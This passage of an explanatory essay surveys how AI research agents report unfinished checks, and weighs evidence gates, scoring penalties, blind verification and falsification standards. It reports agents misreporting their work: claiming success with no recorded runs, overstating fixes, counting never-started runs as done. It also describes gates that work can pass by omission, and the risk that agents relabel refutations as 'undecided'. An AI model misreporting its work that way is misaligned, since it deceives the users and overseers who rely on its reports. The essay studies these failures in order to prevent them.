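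The study's design may have encouraged the stronger claim. The agents had to produce a paper and weren't allowed to report an inconclusive result, so once their ideas failed, a negative paper was the obvious way to finish. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. That agent also ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative finding, but it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas. The fault therefore appeared whether an agent had plenty of money left or none. The study covered only two research questions, so it can't show how common this fault is.

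### What it would take to measure a rate

An agent's wrong rejections can be counted as a share of the working ideas it tests or as a share of all its rejections. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, 20 of which work, and rejects 90, including 12 that work. It has rejected 60% of the working ideas, but only 13% of its rejections are wrong. The first figure matters to someone worried about missed discoveries, and the second to someone deciding whether to trust a particular rejection.

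To estimate the second figure, researchers could draw a random sample of rejected ideas, repair any bugs and test each idea properly with the settings the agent was using at the time. They could start with the traces Prime Intellect has published. If 13 of 100 sampled rejections were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 21%. Testing 100 ideas with eight training runs each would take 800 runs, plus more for comparison. The sample would also have to include ideas the agent dropped without testing, which a log of experiments might not list.

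Counting the rejections that lacked support would take less work, because it needs no new experiments. Reviewers could read the record behind each rejection and decide whether the check had finished, whether the code worked and how large an effect had to be for the check to detect it. At least two people should do this independently, given how often Xu's reviewers disagreed.

Measuring the share of good ideas that an agent rejects requires knowing which ideas are good. Researchers could plant real effects of known size in a data set and count how many the agent rejects. They would also have to include false claims, because otherwise an agent that never rejects anything would get a perfect score.

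## What gets agents to report unfinished checks as unfinished?

An agent whose budget runs out before a check finishes can write "undecided", or it can guess. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models reward guessing. Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the bug-fixing test SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who train or choose models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

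The paper proposes a different rule, which the instructions would state openly. A right answer earns 1 point, "undecided" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If the agent is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so an agent that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering.

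Suppose an agent has to judge 100 claims. It finishes checking 60 of them and judges 57 of those correctly. If it guessed on the other 40, it would be right 60% of the time.

| What the agent does with the 40 unfinished checks | Accuracy scoring | Scoring with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 81 | 24 |
| Reports "undecided" | 57 | 48 |

The scoring rule can also change how agents rank. Claude Code ranked below random guessing on the nuclear claims discussed earlier. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have ranked above random guessing, scoring −17 per 100 claims compared with roughly −60.

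Kalai and colleagues propose this rule but don't test it. Because it needs questions with known answers, developers can use it to train an agent but not to score the agent's verdicts on open research questions. The rule also deals with uncertainty, and whether a check finished is usually not uncertain. If an agent did six training runs, the log shows six, so a report of ten isn't a reasonable guess, and software can catch the error by comparing the report with the log.

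### Evidence gates

An evidence gate is software that keeps a claim out of the report until it finds a record of the completed check. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system with two of them. Before a task runs, the agent writes a contract that names the run's identifier, the files the run must produce and the measurements it must log. Three reviewing agents reject the contract if it is incomplete or contains a placeholder such as "to be generated". After the run, a program looks up the identifier in MLflow, a tool for logging machine-learning experiments. It checks that the run's status is "finished", that the files exist and that any required measurements fall within the agreed range. If a task fails at either gate, the agent gets up to two more attempts.

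Chen tried three versions on eight short machine-learning tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one run per task. An agent told to criticise its own work, but given no gates, claimed success on all eight tasks, but none passed the check of the records. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders. The whole set took 26 minutes instead of 24.

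The contrast is smaller than it looks because logging was optional for the agent without gates. "None verified" means that it left no adequate record, and it may still have done some of the work. Chen also reports a 25% "hallucination" rate for a version with only the second gate, but that gate caught both failures, so neither would have reached a reader. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether five or six of the other tasks passed.) In this test, then, the first gate mainly prevented wasted runs. It also blocked one task, which the version without it had completed and verified, according to the task-by-task results.

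A gate like this can establish that a run finished, but the agent may still claim more than the run showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes 235 claims that overstated what an agent had accomplished, some made after the recorded tests had passed. In one case, an agent raised a search tool's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default.

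The gate can be faulty too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested a catalogue of gates that had already passed review and shipped. They found 47 that a worker could satisfy by leaving out what the gate was meant to examine. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled those on its list of real ones, so an invented case from a series of court reports not represented on that list passed unexamined. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work in the original test set, but they wrongly accepted 23.3% of work damaged in new ways.

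A gate that doesn't run can also let a claim through. On GitHub, a software-hosting service, a project can require certain checks before anyone merges new code, but a check marked "skipped" satisfies the requirement. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) therefore advises developers to make sure that a skipped evidence check is reported as a failure.

That rule is sensible for blocking code, but "failure" is the wrong verdict on a research claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues give their gates a third possible result, "I cannot tell". A gate fails the work if a file the worker was supposed to produce won't open, and returns "I cannot tell" if the broken file belongs to the checker. A research report should leave the claim undecided in both cases.

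### What strictness costs

In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured both what a gate prevents and what it holds back. Their agent reviewed public records and had to state the strongest conclusion that its checks justified. For example, a company might accept a report of a software flaw for investigation if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory. PRIME fixes such rules before the first check and stores a digital fingerprint of them, so no one can quietly change the requirements after a disappointing result. A separate program then records each result and rejects any conclusion that the results don't justify.

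Showing the agent the rules didn't have the same effect. On 480 tasks, a basic agent gave conclusions that the records didn't support on 13.0% of tasks. An agent that could see the full requirements and its own recorded results did so on 26.7%, partly because it stated conclusions more often. In 67 cases, its own recorded results ruled out every way of justifying the conclusion. The gate brought the rate to zero, which follows from the design on these tasks because the gate and the scorer apply the same rules to the same facts.

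The harder test replaced some of the exact checks with judgements about a text, such as whether a clinical trial admits only adults. The gate can't correct a wrong judgement after accepting it, and 11 of 240 tasks (4.6%) ended in a false conclusion. Khosravi and Huo then added blind verification. Before the system accepted a judgement, it asked the same model the question again in a new conversation, without showing it the first answer. If the two answers differed, the system rejected the judgement and left the question open.

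The verifier refused 65 judgements, and 46 of them were correct:

| First judgement | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 216 | 46 |
| Wrong | 6 | 19 |

The verifier stopped 76% of the wrong judgements but also 18% of the correct ones. Because most judgements were correct, 71% of its refusals were mistakes. Anyone who read "refused by the verifier" as "refuted" would usually be wrong. PRIME avoids this error by treating a refused judgement as unsettled.

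With blind verification, the number of tasks with false conclusions fell from 11 to 2, while the average score for supported conclusions fell from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100. On those figures, blind verification is worth using if a false conclusion does at least about two-thirds as much harm as the strongest correct conclusion does good. That is probably true of a report that others will build on, and less clearly true of a first list of ideas to explore. The estimate comes from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which is far weaker than current models, so the balance may differ for newer agents.

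Gates that enforce a procedure can be much more disruptive. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a gate required agents to include progress markers as they worked. It ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and 1.6% because the agent had claimed completion too early, so most of the runs it stopped were unfinished and had a formatting fault.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter system on bug-fixing tasks with a 30-minute limit. The system requires matching records for each assignment, file, test report and review before work can move to the next stage. It solved 7 of 19 tasks, compared with 11 of 19 for an agent with a simpler independent review and 14 of 20 for an ordinary coding agent. None of the 19 strict runs reached final sign-off, even when the fix was correct. The samples are small, and the researchers call the study exploratory because they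 stopped at 60 of 140 planned runs after seeing interim results.

### Plans, completion lists and saved results

A gate can only check for the records on its list. An agent that writes its own list can leave a check off, as happened with the completion checker that reported "41/41" after four planned runs had never started. The list should come from the plan, not from the program that launches the runs. The harness can store the plan before work begins, give every check an identifier and set each check's status to "never started". Only an entry in the harness's log should change that status, so a check that the launch program leaves out will still be listed as "never started".

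Agents often have to make their own lists of checks because nobody gives them one. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses, none of the harnesses showed the agent the standard its work had to meet. The researchers inspected 45 failed tasks from Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness. The agent had mostly kept its intermediate work but lacked a reliable way to verify that it had finished. In three cases it noticed a discrepancy, attributed it to something other than its own work and stopped.

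*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, is an example of counting results against the plan. It scheduled 810 runs, with three versions of the agent each attempting 90 tasks three times. Because some outcomes were missing, the researchers could not make the main comparison as planned. They instead reported the observed differences with best- and worst-case bounds. In an additional set of runs with Gemini, the ranking of the three versions stayed the same however the missing results might have turned out.

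This accounting is practical, but none of the gate experiments described above isolates the effect of a plan-based list on agents' honesty. Nor can we tell from Khosravi and Huo's results how much fixing the rules in advance contributed, because every version of PRIME did so. The case for both practices rests mainly on the errors they would have exposed.

Saving intermediate results, or checkpointing, reduces the number of unfinished checks. Suppose a check takes 100 hours and has a 2% chance of interruption in each hour. If every interruption sends it back to the start, it will take about 324 hours on average. If the harness saves its progress every hour and resumes from there, it will take about 101 hours, plus the time needed to restart. For the image classifier, the harness would save each training run's accuracy, settings and random seed as soon as the run ends, so that an agent with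 new funds can do only the remaining runs.

*LoopSkill* includes a more careful form of resumption. If a worker's reply gets lost, the system looks up the saved report under the original job instead of assigning the job again, because the work may exist even though the reply was lost. *Bounded Loops* reserves part of the budget so that an agent that hits its limit can still write down where it stopped. Both features exist, but *LoopSkill*'s 30-minute tasks show little about how much work recovery would save over several days. Zhao and colleagues say their study did not cover long work with many interruptions. Chen recommends checking saved progress during longer experiments but leaves this to future work.

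### Trying to break a claim before reporting it

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a falsification-first standard for claims that agents draw from existing data. A result would count as complete only if it came with the best attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own results, but doing so took time that they could spend on another paper. Fa and Culjak argue that agents remove this excuse, because they can produce both analyses and attempts to refute them with almost no effort.

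To show the danger, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and each produced the result it was asked for. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.068 to 0.023 points lower. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

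The example shows how far an agent's instructions can shape its conclusion, but the second result doesn't refute the first, because its interval is more than twice as wide and includes the first agent's estimate. An agent told to attack a claim can therefore produce a null result just by choosing a weaker analysis, and "no evidence of an association" will sound like a refutation.

The proposal also has the opposite weakness, because a claim can appear to survive attacks that never finished. Suppose an agent plans ten independent attacks on a claim that is as likely to be false as true. Each attack has a 30% chance of refuting the claim if it is false and no chance if it is true. If all ten finish and none refutes the claim, the chance that it is false falls to about 3%. If only four finish and none refutes it, the chance is about 19%, and if all ten crash, it stays at 50%. The agent could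 truthfully report "No attack refuted the claim" in all three cases. Fa and Culjak give no rule for unfinished attacks, so their standard needs the same records as any other check.

Part of the approach already works in POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues that Fa and Culjak describe. POPPER designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines their results in a way that limits false positives. In a comparison, it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians did, in much less time. But it only reanalyses existing data. If those data share a flaw, every test may miss it, so Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments too.

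### Could agents hide refutations under "undecided"?

Offering more labels and taking votes did not stop models from picking a side too readily, but incentives can push agents the other way, toward overusing "undecided". An agent that loses 3 points for each wrong verdict may learn to avoid verdicts, and one trained to produce attractive papers may report an unwelcome refutation as "undecided".

The best protection is not to let the agent decide how to classify a result. The plan can state in advance which results would support the claim and which would refute it, for example with the confidence-interval rule described earlier, and ordinary code can apply that rule. The agent could still get around the rule by calling the check invalid after seeing the result, so the plan should also list what would make a check invalid, and the harness should keep the original result whatever happens afterwards.

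*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two statuses that an agent might otherwise merge. A "blocked" claim lacks the evidence it needs, while a "contradicted" claim has evidence against it. For example, a pilot run contradicted the project's own claim that two methods of auditing reports agreed 100% of the time, and the system kept both the claim and the contradicting result.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the undecided records. If 5% of a large set should have been reported as refutations, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling will probably miss a rare case, but it is likely to catch an agent that regularly reports refutations as undecided.

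### Would reports fill up with unverified claims?

Listing 40 undecided claims beside 60 settled ones makes a report harder to use, and a hurried reader may mistake some of the 40 for findings. Deleting them would be worse, because nobody could then tell that the agent had tried to settle 100. *ResearchLoop* offers a good compromise in which only claims that pass its gate can appear as results in the paper, while blocked claims stay in a separate record and carry over to the next version of the project.

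It is less certain whether this improves reports. On 16 analysis tasks, each run three times, the share of unsupported claims was 8.4 percentage points lower with *ResearchLoop* than with an ordinary agent, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.081 in a test across tasks). An earlier experiment with 225 runs found no effect from the gate. The measure was also lenient, because a program counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, measurement or calculation that existed, even if that evidence didn't justify the claim. Xia and Wang warn that gates can become paperwork if they reward the amount of documentation.

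*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) proposes measuring "audit effort", the work readers have to do to check a research agent's report. This measure would count against a system that gives readers too many records to go through. The paper's other three measures are how many claims have sources, whether the sources support them, and whether the report shows contradictions. It also recommends checking claims while the agent writes instead of after publication, though all of these are only proposals so far.

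### Is it better to finish a check than to label it?

Finishing a check is usually better than labelling it unfinished, if the agent has the resources to finish it. A labelled unfinished check still leaves the reader without an answer, and time spent on records could go towards more experiments. *PRIME* partly supports this view. With the gate alone, the agent's average score for supported conclusions was 30.1 out of 100, compared with 38.0 without a gate, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion that passed the gate.

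But the same records made it possible to finish the work, because they showed which checks were still open. When the system used them to show the agent which open checks could justify a stronger conclusion, the score rose to 45.5. When it also ran the remaining checks itself after the agent stopped, the score reached 59.2, the highest possible on those tasks. This took less than one extra check per task on average.

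Those tasks were favourable because they had exact checks and known places to look. When Khosravi and Huo applied PRIME to the American requirements on when clinical trials must report their results, running the remaining checks raised the score from 32.3 to 47.7, but also raised the share of unsupported conclusions from 0.3% to 3.2%. The model that wrote the rules had left out the extensions that some trials can obtain, and most of the errors involved trials that had filed for an extension. The checks had finished and were correctly labelled as finished, but the rule for turning their results into a verdict was wrong.
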